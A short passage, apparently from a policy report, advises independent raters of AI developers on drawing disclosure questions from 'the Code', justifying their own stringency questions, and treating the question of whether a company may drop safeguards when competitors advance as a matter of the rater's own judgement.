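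For now, a rater should take its disclosure questions from the Code where it can, write its own questions on stringency, and publish its reason for each of those. It can cite the Code when it demands that companies explain their exceptions. Developers, governments and raters still disagree about whether a company may drop its safeguards because a competitor has gone ahead, so a rater that scores this should present the answer as its own judgement.
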